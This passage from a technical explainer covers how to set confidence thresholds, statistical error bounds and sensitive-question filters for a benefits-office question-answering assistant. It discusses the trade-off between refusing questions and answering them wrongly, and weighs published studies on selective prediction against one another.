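With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.80 limits the chance of error for any single answer to 20%. Most answers score well above the threshold, so the overall error rate is much lower, here 6.3%. An office that wanted an overall error rate of no more than 20% could answer all 1,000 questions, because only 18.4% of the drafts are wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it would refuse 300 questions unnecessarily.

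### The risk–coverage curve

Engineers plot such results as a *risk–coverage curve*, with coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among answers on the vertical axis. The office's curve has four measured points:

| Coverage | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among answers | 2.0% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

The curve falls steeply from right to left, then flattens. Refusing the first 10% of questions lowers the error rate by 5.7 percentage points, while refusing the last 30% lowers it by only 4.3 points.

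The curve's shape depends on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. With random scores, the curve would be flat at 18.4%, since refusals would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. With perfect ranking, the error rate would be zero up to 81.6% coverage, the share of drafts that are right, and would then rise to 18.4% at full coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area is 0.184 for the random scores and 0.018 for the perfect ones. For the office's scores it is about 0.055, assuming the error rate stays at 2% below 40% coverage. The area helps compare scoring methods, but it averages over many thresholds that no operator would use. Two curves can also cross, so an office that expects to answer about 70% of questions should compare methods at that coverage.

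### From a test result to a guarantee

A different set of 1,000 questions would give somewhat different figures. If 8 of 400 answers were wrong this time, the true error rate could be 1% or 3%. The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, published in 1934, gives an upper limit on the true rate. It is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 8 or fewer errors in 400 answers. Here the bound is 3.6%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

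Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a formula for the upper limit on the error rate. For k errors in n answers, the 95% limit is the 0.95 quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 8 errors in 400 answers, the spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, 9, 392). They also use a simpler limit, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln 20 / 2n) to the observed error rate.

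| Threshold | Errors / answers | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 / 1,000 | 18.4% | 20.5% | 22.3% |
| 0.50 | 114 / 900 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | 44 / 700 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.95 | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.1% |

If the office has promised an error rate of at most 7%, the test does not support that promise at a threshold of 0.80. The threshold appears to meet it, but the 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 8.0%. The office would need a stricter threshold or more test questions. The Hoeffding limit is especially loose when errors are rare, so there is little reason to use it when a spreadsheet can calculate the other limit.

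Confirming a very low error rate requires a large test. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The office needs to test enough answers to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers count only the questions that the system answers. At 40% coverage, the office would need about 750 questions to get 299 answers. It should also plan for more than the minimum, because even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without a mistake.

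The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions. When the government changes the housing benefit rules, for example, the old limit no longer applies. The guarantee also depends on what the testers count as correct. In one of their two tests, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. An answer with the wrong number or date could easily score that high, and the limit would then be too low.

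### Testing several thresholds on the same data

The Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for a single threshold that the operator chose before seeing the results. An operator is more likely to try many thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is too high, and keeping the most permissive threshold makes such a false pass more likely to be selected. If 20 such tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 64%. The tests overlap, because every answer that scores above 0.90 also scores above 0.85, so the chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

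One remedy is for the operator to list K thresholds in advance and test each at 5%/K. The chance of any false pass is then at most 5%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual thresholds. With the office's four thresholds, each test uses 1.25%, and the limit for 0.95 rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. The number of answers needed grows slowly as thresholds are added. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 117 answers without a mistake with 20 thresholds, compared with 59 with one.

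The operator can also split the checked questions in half, choose a threshold using one half, and calculate the limit from the other. This is the easiest method to explain, but it leaves fewer answers for the final test.

A third method, fixed-sequence testing, starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% because the procedure goes wrong only if it passes the first threshold in the sequence whose true error rate is too high, and that test has at most a 5% chance of passing. The strictest threshold must let through enough answers to have a chance of passing, since even 30 answers with no errors are too few to rule out an error rate of 5%.

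Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for the divided version and report using fixed-sequence testing in their experiments. However, their proof does not cover the procedure they print, which tries every score in the data at the full 5% and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes, without stopping at a failure. This seems to have affected one of their results. For the model Vicuna 13B with a limit of 5%, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and in those 14 the error rate on the remaining questions averaged 5.5%. Under the guarantee, the threshold should be too permissive in no more than about five of the 100 splits. Fourteen splits of the same questions are weak evidence, though, and in most other settings the average error rate stayed below the limit.

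### Guarantees that hold on average

Some recent methods let the system answer more questions by giving a weaker guarantee. In *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026), a threshold passes if the number of errors plus one is no more than the limit multiplied by the number of answers. At 0.80, the office has 44 errors in 700 answers. With a limit of 7%, the threshold passes because 44 + 1 is less than 49 (7% of 700), although it failed the Clopper–Pearson test. With no errors and a limit of 5%, 20 answers are enough, instead of the 59 required by the Clopper–Pearson test.

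The error rate is guaranteed to stay within the limit only on average over the sets of test questions the office might have drawn. This does not give 95% confidence in the particular threshold the office gets. In one experiment with a 5% limit, the error rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits. An average so close to the limit suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. That may be acceptable to a company that sets hundreds of thresholds, but an office that sets only one and is accountable for it would be safer with Clopper–Pearson.

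The gain is largest for weaker models. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, with a limit of 10%, the method kept 60% of the right answers from the small model Qwen2.5 3B, while Clopper–Pearson kept 52% and Hoeffding kept 39%. For Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, the method and Clopper–Pearson both kept more than 99%, even with a limit of 5%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a system that passes low-confidence questions to a second model before refusing. With a limit of 5%, Qwen2.5 3B alone could answer 20.3% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B alone could answer 33.4%. Together they answered 33.9%. Adding the smaller model hardly increased coverage, but it gave about half of the answers, using less computation than the larger model. The operator has to choose the two thresholds together, because the combined system exceeded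 the limit when the researchers set each one separately.

An error limit can also apply to all questions instead of only those answered. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the harm per question received from the harm per answer given. At a threshold of 0.95, the office's assistant makes 8 errors per 1,000 questions, or 0.8%, but 2% of its answers are wrong. The rate per question suits an office with a fixed budget for correcting mistakes, while the rate per answer matters more to a claimant who has just received one. A very unreliable system can still meet a limit per question. If the assistant answered only 10 of the 1,000 questions and got 5 wrong, its error rate per question would be 0.5%.

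Their method can also score the harm of an error from 0 to 1, so a wrong telephone number could count as 0.1 and a wrong eviction deadline as 1. It uses checked examples to calculate a number E for each new answer, such that E multiplied by the unknown harm averages at most 1. To keep the average harm per question within a limit α, the system answers only if E is at least 1/α. For every answer it gives, α × E is then at least 1, so the harm is at most α × E × harm, which averages at most α. This avoids testing a list of thresholds, but again the guarantee holds only on average.

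### Measured trade-offs

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), is an early example of a question-answering language model with a threshold. It used Google to find web pages and quoted them word for word as evidence for each answer. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scored the candidate answers. If the best score was below the threshold, the system replied "I don't know".

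An answer passed if human raters judged it plausible and supported by its quotation. When GopherCite answered every question, 80% of its answers to 115 short factual questions passed, as did 67% of its answers to 121 questions that needed an explanation. When it answered only the 70% of questions whose answers a second model scored highest, the pass rates rose to over 90% and over 80%. These scores worked better for selecting answers than the probabilities that the answering model gave its own text.

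The samples were small, with about 80 factual questions left after the refusals. Eight failures in 80 answers would give a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 17% on the failure rate. A supported answer can also be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raising a threshold on this kind of score removes poorly supported answers, but it removes false ones only where the evidence is sound.

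Hospital records are a harder case. In *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, Song, Jeong and Sung (2025) tested an agent that writes code to look up answers in patient databases. They used 580 questions for each of two databases and measured what share of all questions the agent could answer correctly while limiting errors to a given percentage of the answers it gave.

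| Database | No limit on errors | At most 30% wrong | At most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 62.1% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| eICU | 59.8% | 25.3% | 2.2% |

With the 10% limit, the agent answered only about 19 of the 580 MIMIC-III questions correctly. These results are optimistic because the best threshold is chosen using the same questions on which the results are reported. If the agent gave 19 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate would be about 27%, before any correction for trying several thresholds. Two other agents with the same kind of confidence score could not meet the 30% limit at any threshold.

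Refusing the least confident answers can make the error rate worse, but it lowered the rate in one test from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026). The study used six language models to break scientific claims and questions into conditions. A separate model then compared each condition with the evidence, and the strength of its judgement served as the confidence score. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, about 60% of the results were wrong when the system answered everything, and about 50% of the remaining results were wrong after it refused a fifth of the claims. Nearly every refused result was wrong, so the system lost almost no correct ones.

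On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six models had a higher error rate at 90% and 80% coverage than at full coverage. For Flan-T5, the most accurate of them, the rate rose from 44.0% to 45.1% and then 46.3%. The paper states that refusals substantially reduced errors on both sets, but its PubMedQA figures at these coverages show an increase. A few refusals can therefore raise the error rate, and an office can detect this only with a risk–coverage curve from its own questions.

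Dong and Shinnou's results show how the refusal rate changes as the error limit tightens. They scored answers by semantic entropy, using ten samples per question. The table gives their Clopper–Pearson results for Qwen2.5 7B on CommonsenseQA. Without refusals, 21.2% of the model's answers were wrong.

| Error limit | Error rate on new questions | Right answers kept | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
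| 20% | 19.2% | 97% | 95% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 88% | 81% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 77% | 66% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 57% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The paper describes the third column as the share of all questions answered, but the figures fit the share of right answers kept. Wang and colleagues define the same measure that way in a study with nearly identical results. Weaker models could not always meet strict limits. For Vicuna 7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong, the procedure found no threshold for a 5% limit in any of the 100 splits.

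These studies are easier to compare using the measure from the four-band example, right answers lost per error avoided. The figures below are estimates from the published results, per 100 questions. The last column shows the expected loss if the system refused questions at random.

| System and test | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | Lost per error avoided | If refused at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
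| GopherCite, factual questions, 30% refused | 13 | 17 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| GopherCite, explanations, 30% refused | 19 | 11 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Health-record agent, MIMIC-III, 30% error limit | 19 | 18 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek, SciFact, 20% refused | 20 | Under 1 | Under 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Flan-T5, PubMedQA, 20% refused | 7 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA, 10% error limit | 15 | 18 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

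Except on PubMedQA, the confidence scores did better than chance, and the first refusals lost fewer than two right answers for each error avoided. Further refusals lose more right answers per error avoided. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% loses nearly four for Qwen2.5 7B, and tightening it from 30% to 10% loses about two for the health-record agent, which then gives only three right answers per 100 questions. A hospital that considers an error worse than losing two or three right answers should therefore have this agent refuse almost every question, and would gain more from a better agent than from a different threshold.

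## Applying the filter and the threshold together

In a month with 1,000 questions, 100 of them sensitive, the benefits office's filter routes away 135, including 45 ordinary ones, and passes 865, including 10 sensitive ones. Suppose the confidence threshold then refuses 20% of those 865, or 173. The assistant leaves 308 questions unanswered, or 30.8%. This is less than 13.5% plus 20% because the second rate applies only to questions that pass the filter. Coverage is 0.865 × 0.80, or 69.2%.

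The table divides the 308 refusals by cause. It assumes that the model would have answered 90% of the ordinary questions correctly and that the threshold happens to stop 2 of the 10 sensitive questions the filter missed.

| Refused by | Sensitive | Ordinary, answer would have been right | Ordinary, answer would have been wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 90 | 40 | 5 | 135 |
| Threshold | 2 | 111 | 60 | 173 |
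| Total | 92 | 151 | 65 | 308 |

The assistant answers the other 692 questions, with 659 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 8 leaks. The threshold causes 111 of the 151 false refusals, so an office that wants fewer of them should examine the threshold before it loosens the filter.

### Order of the steps

The assistant would refuse the same 308 questions if it checked confidence first, because a question has to pass both checks to get an answer. But the recorded causes would change. Suppose 27 of the 135 flagged questions would also have produced drafts below the threshold. With the threshold first, the log would show 200 low-confidence refusals and 108 sensitivity refusals, instead of 173 and 135. Switching off the filter would add only 108 answers, because the threshold would still block the other 27. To learn the effect of each setting, the office should run both checks on every question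 in a test set and record both results.

In live use, the question filter should come first. The model then doesn't draft answers to 135 questions, and no draft containing the fraud limit ends up in a log. The user also gets the right explanation for a refusal. A low-confidence reply may suggest rewording the question, which would encourage someone asking about the fraud limit to keep trying. The check on drafted answers should come last, since the 173 drafts below the threshold won't be sent and don't need checking.

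The answering model may also refuse on its own, and the wording may not show whether the cause was a lack of knowledge or a safety concern. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that features specific to each kind of refusal emerged sharply in the final layers of open-weight models. There, knowledge-based refusals aligned with signals about what the model knows, and safety-based refusals with signals about norms. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that different kinds of refusal overlap only partly inside a model. Operators who can read a model's activations might therefore be able to use a probe to sort its refusals by cause. Other operators should log these refusals separately and have staff read a sample.

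The benefits office can add up failures from different steps only if it measures them all as shares of the same total. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a step that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong. Its error rate among answers is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate over all questions. They study a chain of models in which each one either answers a question or passes it on, and they give each model a share of the total error allowed. The office could likewise set separate limits for errors and leaks. Its 25 wrong answers and 8 leaks are 2.5% and 0.8% of all questions. If it allows 2% for errors and 1% for leaks, only the threshold needs attention, because leaks through the filter are within their limit.

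If every model in the chain declines, the system still gives the most confident of their answers. Sun and colleagues do not count errors in those answers against the budget, which leaves a gap for any operator who copies the method.

### Setting the threshold on questions that pass the filter

The office should choose its confidence threshold using only questions that pass the filter, because the questions it removes may be unusually easy. The model would answer questions about the fraud limit correctly and confidently, for example, so including them would make the assistant look more accurate than it is for claimants.

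The effect is largest in a test set with many sensitive questions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test questions are sensitive and the filter flags 390 questions in all. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the results might be:

| Test questions | Drafts above the threshold | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 350 | 7 | 2.0% |
| Passed by the filter | 480 | 29 | 6.0% |
| All | 830 | 36 | 4.3% |

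Claimants receive only the answers in the second row, and 6% of those are wrong. If the office wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong, the threshold is too lenient, though it seems to meet the limit when measured on all questions. If the filter instead removes difficult medical questions, a threshold set on all questions will be stricter than necessary.

The statistical guarantees also hold only when the test questions resemble the ones in service. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that a first selection stage breaks this resemblance. They restore it by applying the same selection to test questions and new ones, then using the test questions that pass to set the second threshold. Their first stage selects by confidence rather than subject, but the argument works for both. At least 19 test questions must pass the first stage for a 5% limit, and 99 for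 a 1% limit. These minimums are lower than for the Clopper–Pearson bound because the guarantee holds only on average. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) extends the idea to longer chains, using separate test data at each stage, and finds that every stage needs its own minimum number of surviving cases.

Separate data matter because a component looks better on the examples used to develop it. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) measured this with Claude Sonnet 5, which read values such as prices from receipts. The system accepted each value or sent it to a person for review, and aimed for at most 10% errors among accepted values. When the same data were used to train the confidence score and choose its threshold, 12.7% of accepted values were wrong on average, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 95% of random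 splits. With separate data, the average fell to 9.2%, but the system accepted 27% of values instead of 42%. An office that tunes its filter and threshold on the same questions also risks more errors than it aimed for.

The alternative is to choose the two thresholds as a pair. *CascadeFilter* (2026) does this for a system that sorts records with two small models and sends the remaining cases to a stronger one. It uses a single labelled sample, with statistical tests that stay valid when the operator selects among many pairs. The office could do a simple version of this by listing four filter thresholds and five confidence thresholds in advance and testing each of the 20 pairs at a significance level of 5%/20, or 0.25%. Whichever method it uses, the office has to check the confidence threshold again whenever it changes the filter, because different questions will get through.

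### A joint cost rule

A question that only just passes both the filter and the confidence threshold may still be a bad one to answer, because the risk of a leak and the risk of an error add up. The rule that weighs the harm of errors can be extended to include the risk of a leak.

Let s be the chance that a question is sensitive, and p the chance that the answer is right if the question is ordinary. The loss is R for refusing an ordinary question, L for answering one wrongly, and M for answering a sensitive question, whether or not the answer is right. Right answers to ordinary questions and refusals of sensitive ones have zero loss.

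Answering then costs (1 − s)(1 − p)L + sM on average, and refusing costs (1 − s)R. Answering is the better choice when its cost is no higher. Dividing both sides by (1 − s)L gives the rule:

(1 − p) + (s/(1 − s)) × (M/L) ≤ R/L

The first term is the chance of an error. The second is the odds that the question is sensitive, multiplied by how much worse a leak is than an error. If s is 0, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

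Suppose R is 1, L is 10 and M is 50. The table gives the lowest acceptable value of p for different values of s.

| Chance that the question is sensitive | Lowest acceptable chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 0.5% | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.951 |
| 1.5% | 0.976 |
| 1.9% | 0.997 |
| 2% | None |

The assistant should refuse any question with s above about 1.96%, even if its answer is certain to be right. But refusing only when s is above 1.96% or p is below 0.90 lets through some other questions that it should refuse. For example, a question with s = 1.9% and p = 0.91 passes both cut-offs, but answering it has an expected loss of 1.83 (0.88 from possible errors and 0.95 from a possible leak), compared with 0.98 for refusing.

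Tighter cut-offs make the assistant refuse questions it should answer. If the engineer required s to be at most 1% and p to be at least 0.951, the assistant would refuse that question, but it would also refuse one with no chance of being sensitive and a 92% chance of a right answer. Answering the second question has an expected loss of 0.80, while refusing it has a loss of 1. No pair of separate cut-offs reproduces the rule, because the rule lets a low risk of one kind make up for a higher risk of the other.

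The rule also shows how the filter's quality affects the confidence threshold. Suppose the filter gives only a yes or no, so every question it passes has the same chance of being sensitive. The table compares the office's filter with the stricter and looser settings described earlier, at the same costs.

| Filter setting | Questions passed | Sensitive questions among them | Confidence threshold needed |
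|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 795 | 3 | 0.919 |
| Medium | 865 | 10 | 0.958 |
| Loose | 916 | 25 | None |

With the loose setting, the assistant should answer nothing, because the 25 leaks would carry a total penalty of 1,250, while refusing all 891 ordinary questions would carry a penalty of 891. An office that finds such a result absurd has probably set M too high. A leaked fraud limit may deserve an M of 50, but an opinion on party politics might deserve 2. With M at 2, a question could have up to a one-in-three chance of being sensitive before the rule excluded an answer.

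Estimating s is the hard part. Many filters learn from data in which sensitive questions are far more common than in actual use, so their scores are too high. If half the training questions were sensitive, a score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If only one question in ten is sensitive in use, the odds should be nine times lower, 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. This correction assumes that the sensitive questions in training are typical of those in use.

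Even after the correction, small values of s are hard to check. If staff find 10 sensitive questions among 1,000 with similar filter scores, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the required p rises from about 0.92 to 0.99 over that range. A sensible approximation is to divide questions into three bands by filter score. The assistant would answer questions that are clearly ordinary when its confidence is above the usual threshold, answer borderline ones when it is above a stricter threshold, and route the rest elsewhere.

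### Comparison with unfamiliar inputs

The joint rule has the same form as one that Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived for image classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may meet a blurred cat, which it could get wrong, or an aeroplane, for which it has no right label. Engineers had mostly studied these two problems separately. The paper's rule combines them, rejecting an image when

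(1 − c_in − c_out) × (chance of error) + c_out × (outlier ratio) > c_in

The outlier ratio measures how much more likely the image is to appear among unfamiliar images than among familiar ones. c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar image, and c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. c_in corresponds to R, c_out to M, and the weight on errors to L. If c_out is 0, the result is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, errors have no weight and the decision depends only on unfamiliarity.

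Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that relying on a confidence threshold alone can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. In their example, a classifier assigns equal probability to every class it was trained on, however likely the image is to belong to some other class. Its confidence is the same for every image, so no threshold can separate the images that belong to other classes.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on everyday objects was tested on a mixture of those and photographs of house numbers. Errors were combined over many refusal rates, so lower figures are better. Confidence alone scored 0.318, an earlier method that multiplies the two scores got 0.295, and adding them according to the rule got 0.223. The benefit depends on the quality of the second score. With a different measure of unfamiliarity, the combined rule improved to 0.204 on house numbers, but on pictures of textures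 it scored 0.461, worse than the 0.350 for confidence alone. Adding a poor filter score to a good confidence score could likewise make the benefits assistant worse.

*SCOD* (2024) confirms that the best rule plots the two scores against each other and separates the cases to accept from those to reject with a straight line, choosing at random for some cases on the line.

The arithmetic carries over to sensitive questions because it needs only a probability and a penalty for error, but the methods for estimating the probability do not carry over. An image is unfamiliar because it differs from the training data, so software can look for such differences without any examples of aeroplanes. The fraud question looks much like other questions about bank accounts, and its answer is in the manual. It is sensitive because the office decided so, and the office could reverse that decision without any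 change in the data. The office therefore needs labelled examples of sensitive questions, while the simplest image methods need no labelled examples of unfamiliar images. People who want the fraud limit may also reword their questions until one passes the filter.

### Stricter thresholds for some categories

If a category is sensitive only because a wrong answer does grave harm, the office can answer questions in it above a stricter threshold, which the cost rule gives. If a refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and an ordinary error as 10, the usual threshold is 0.90. If a wrong eviction deadline counts as 50, the threshold for eviction questions should be 0.98.

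The filter now has to recognise eviction questions so that the system can apply the right threshold. Any questions the filter misses will get the looser one. When the filter's classification is uncertain, the system can use the expected cost of an error. If there is a one-in-four chance that a question is about eviction, that cost is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20, which gives a threshold of 0.95.

Without separate thresholds, a good overall result can hide a bad one in an important category. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are about evictions and other risky subjects.

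| Category | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Other | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The overall error rate would satisfy a 5% limit, since its Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 4%. But a tenant who asks about an eviction has about a one-in-eight chance of getting a wrong answer. Suppose a stricter threshold for risky questions cuts the number of answers from 100 to 50, of which 2 are wrong. The stricter threshold prevents 10 errors but loses 40 right answers, so it is worthwhile if preventing one of these errors is worth more than four right answers.

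A single threshold can also fail when the mix of questions changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions, aiming for at most 10% wrong answers. They then raised the share of hard questions to half. The single threshold exceeded the error limit in 47% of 500 random splits of the data for Qwen3 4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels reduced these figures to 0%, 0% and 11%.

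Each model's own confidence scores determined which questions counted as hard, so the change in the mix of questions may have been an unusually severe test of a confidence threshold. But the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials when the researchers used another model's scores to define difficulty.

The full method, called hierarchical group-conditional control, arranges groups in a tree, such as all questions, then housing questions, then eviction questions. The system first compares the confidence score with the threshold for the narrowest group. If the score is too low, the system moves to the next broader group, whose threshold is based only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. The method divides the permitted 5% chance of a bad threshold among all the groups, which is meant to make the limits hold for every group at once.

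The researchers measured the cost of this method without any change in the mix of questions:

| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, full method | Trials over the limit, single threshold | Trials over the limit, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

The loss of 22 to 37 percentage points for Llama and Qwen comes from the full method rather than from separate thresholds alone, which had already fixed most of the failures in the earlier test. About 11 of Qwen's 37 points came from dividing the 5% among the groups, which did not visibly change the number of failures. The single threshold's failure rates of 9% to 11% exceed the intended 5% even with a stable mix. A likely reason is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes.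 Chance variation in the test questions would raise the rates further.

Much of the full method's protection comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues made a single threshold strict enough to answer the same share of questions as the full method, the error rate in the worst-affected difficulty group exceeded the limit in 1% of trials for Qwen with either method, and in about 2% for Llama. An office could therefore raise its single threshold until every category meets its limit. It would still have to measure errors by category to know when to stop, and it would refuse many easy questions about renewal dates to protect tenants facing eviction.

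Separate thresholds helped on Gurram's receipts, where only 49% of the values were right. A single threshold with a strict guarantee could accept only 9.1% of the values. Grouping the values by how well the software could locate them in the document, and giving each group its own threshold, raised this to 17.1%. On a set of forms where 68% of the values were right, the single threshold accepted 28.0% and separate ones only 14.9%, because each group had less data. Separate thresholds also didn't help when the confidence score already took the type of field into account. The office should first try including each question's category in the confidence score, and use separate thresholds if the score still ranks answers poorly across categories.

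If a category of questions has its own prompt, it also needs its own threshold. In another test by Salem and colleagues, a threshold set with the usual prompt gave an error rate of 7.3% among the questions answered. The same threshold gave 20.3% when the prompt asked Qwen to reason step by step. Resetting the threshold for that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

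### Categories too small to certify

Each category needs enough checked answers to support its own limit. If all 25 of the assistant's answers about evictions are right, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate is still 11.3%, so the office cannot claim a rate below 10%. It would need 29 answers without a mistake. If it wants the limits for five categories to all hold at once, each test can allow only a 1% chance of error, and the office would need 44 answers without a mistake in each category.

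A stricter limit may be impractical. If 1% of questions are about evictions and the assistant answers half of those, collecting the 59 error-free answers needed for a 5% limit would take 11,800 questions of all kinds, or nearly a year at 1,000 a month. The rules may have changed by then. Staff can write extra test questions, but the guarantee will then apply to questions like those and not necessarily to the ones tenants ask.

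The number of answers falls further as the threshold rises, which makes exact control harder. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) quantify this effect in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. If a method can miss its target by β, measured over all questions, the error rate among answers can exceed its limit by β/r, where r is the share of questions answered. A miss of half a percentage point can become one point if the system answers half the questions, or ten points if it answers 5%. The paper also gives an exact counterexample to the average guarantee of LEC, the method described earlier that certifies thresholds with fewer answers, so relying on that guarantee is risky for small categories.

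Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Errors in Gurram's data clustered within receipts, so the values provided only about half as much evidence as independent values would have. When he treated each receipt as one case, the strict guarantee allowed the system to accept 6.0% of values on average, and none in 47.5% of splits. Under the less demanding assumption that values were independent, the system still accepted only 4.7% of values at a 5% limit, and none in a smaller set with about 200 receipts for choosing thresholds. The office would have the same problem if one claimant asked ten questions about the same eviction notice.

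If the office can't certify a category, it can merge it with a similar one, accept a looser limit, or send the questions to an adviser until it has more data. Merging makes sense only if errors do similar harm and are about equally common in both categories. Otherwise the merged figure hides the difference that separate thresholds were meant to reveal.

### Thresholds that depend on the subject and the user

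Some designers also adjust the threshold to the person asking. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, calculate each threshold as a base value plus an adjustment for the subject minus an adjustment for the user's trustworthiness. For the safety score, the subject adjustment raises the base of 0.80 to 0.95 for medicine and lowers it to 0.70 for creative writing. The system also scores confidence, limits of knowledge and suitability to the context, and refuses if any score falls below its threshold.

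The adaptive version caught 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 80% for fixed thresholds of 0.6, and cut wrongful refusals from 15 to 3. In medicine, the rate of wrongful refusals fell from 15% to 2%. The rule as printed can't produce that fall, because any medical question that reaches 0.95 on the safety score also reaches 0.6, so the stricter threshold can only add refusals. The confidence score is puzzling too, because it rises with the model's uncertainty, yet the rule refuses when the score is low. The software may reverse some of the scales, but the paper doesn't explain this. Until someone reproduces the results, they are weak evidence for the method. In a separate strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt, but half of the prompts it refused were harmless.

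The evidence for using a user's history is even weaker. Sharma and colleagues simulated the users' trust levels. They listed no value for the trust adjustment among their settings and did not test its effect separately from the effect of the subject matter.

Relaxing low-confidence refusals for trusted users is also unsound, because a claimant's good record does not make an answer about eviction deadlines more likely to be right. If the office lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 for these users, their answers would have up to a 20% chance of error, compared with up to 10% for other claimants.

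History is more relevant to the filter, since a series of reworded questions about fraud checks raises the chance that the next question is about them too. A suspicious sequence is a reason to raise s, but the lack of one is not a reason to lower it, because someone planning fraud can ask harmless questions for a month to build trust, while a new claimant with an urgent problem has no record.

A verified role is a better basis for treating users differently. A fraud officer who logs in with a staff account may be entitled to see the limit, and the office can record and review that permission. An adviser who checks every answer against the manual will catch many errors before they do harm, so L is lower for advisers and the cost rule gives them a lower threshold.

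## Training the model to abstain instead of checking its answers

The benefits office applies its confidence threshold outside the answering model, after the model has drafted an answer. In *abstention training*, developers teach the model to reply "I don't know", so the seasonal worker's question about fruit-picking may get that reply instead of a draft answer. The finished system needs no confidence score, but its refusal rate is set during training.

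### Evidence that models already use their confidence

Even without special training, language models tend to decline to answer when they are less confident. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. Confidence in the first round predicted whether GPT-4o declined in the second about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

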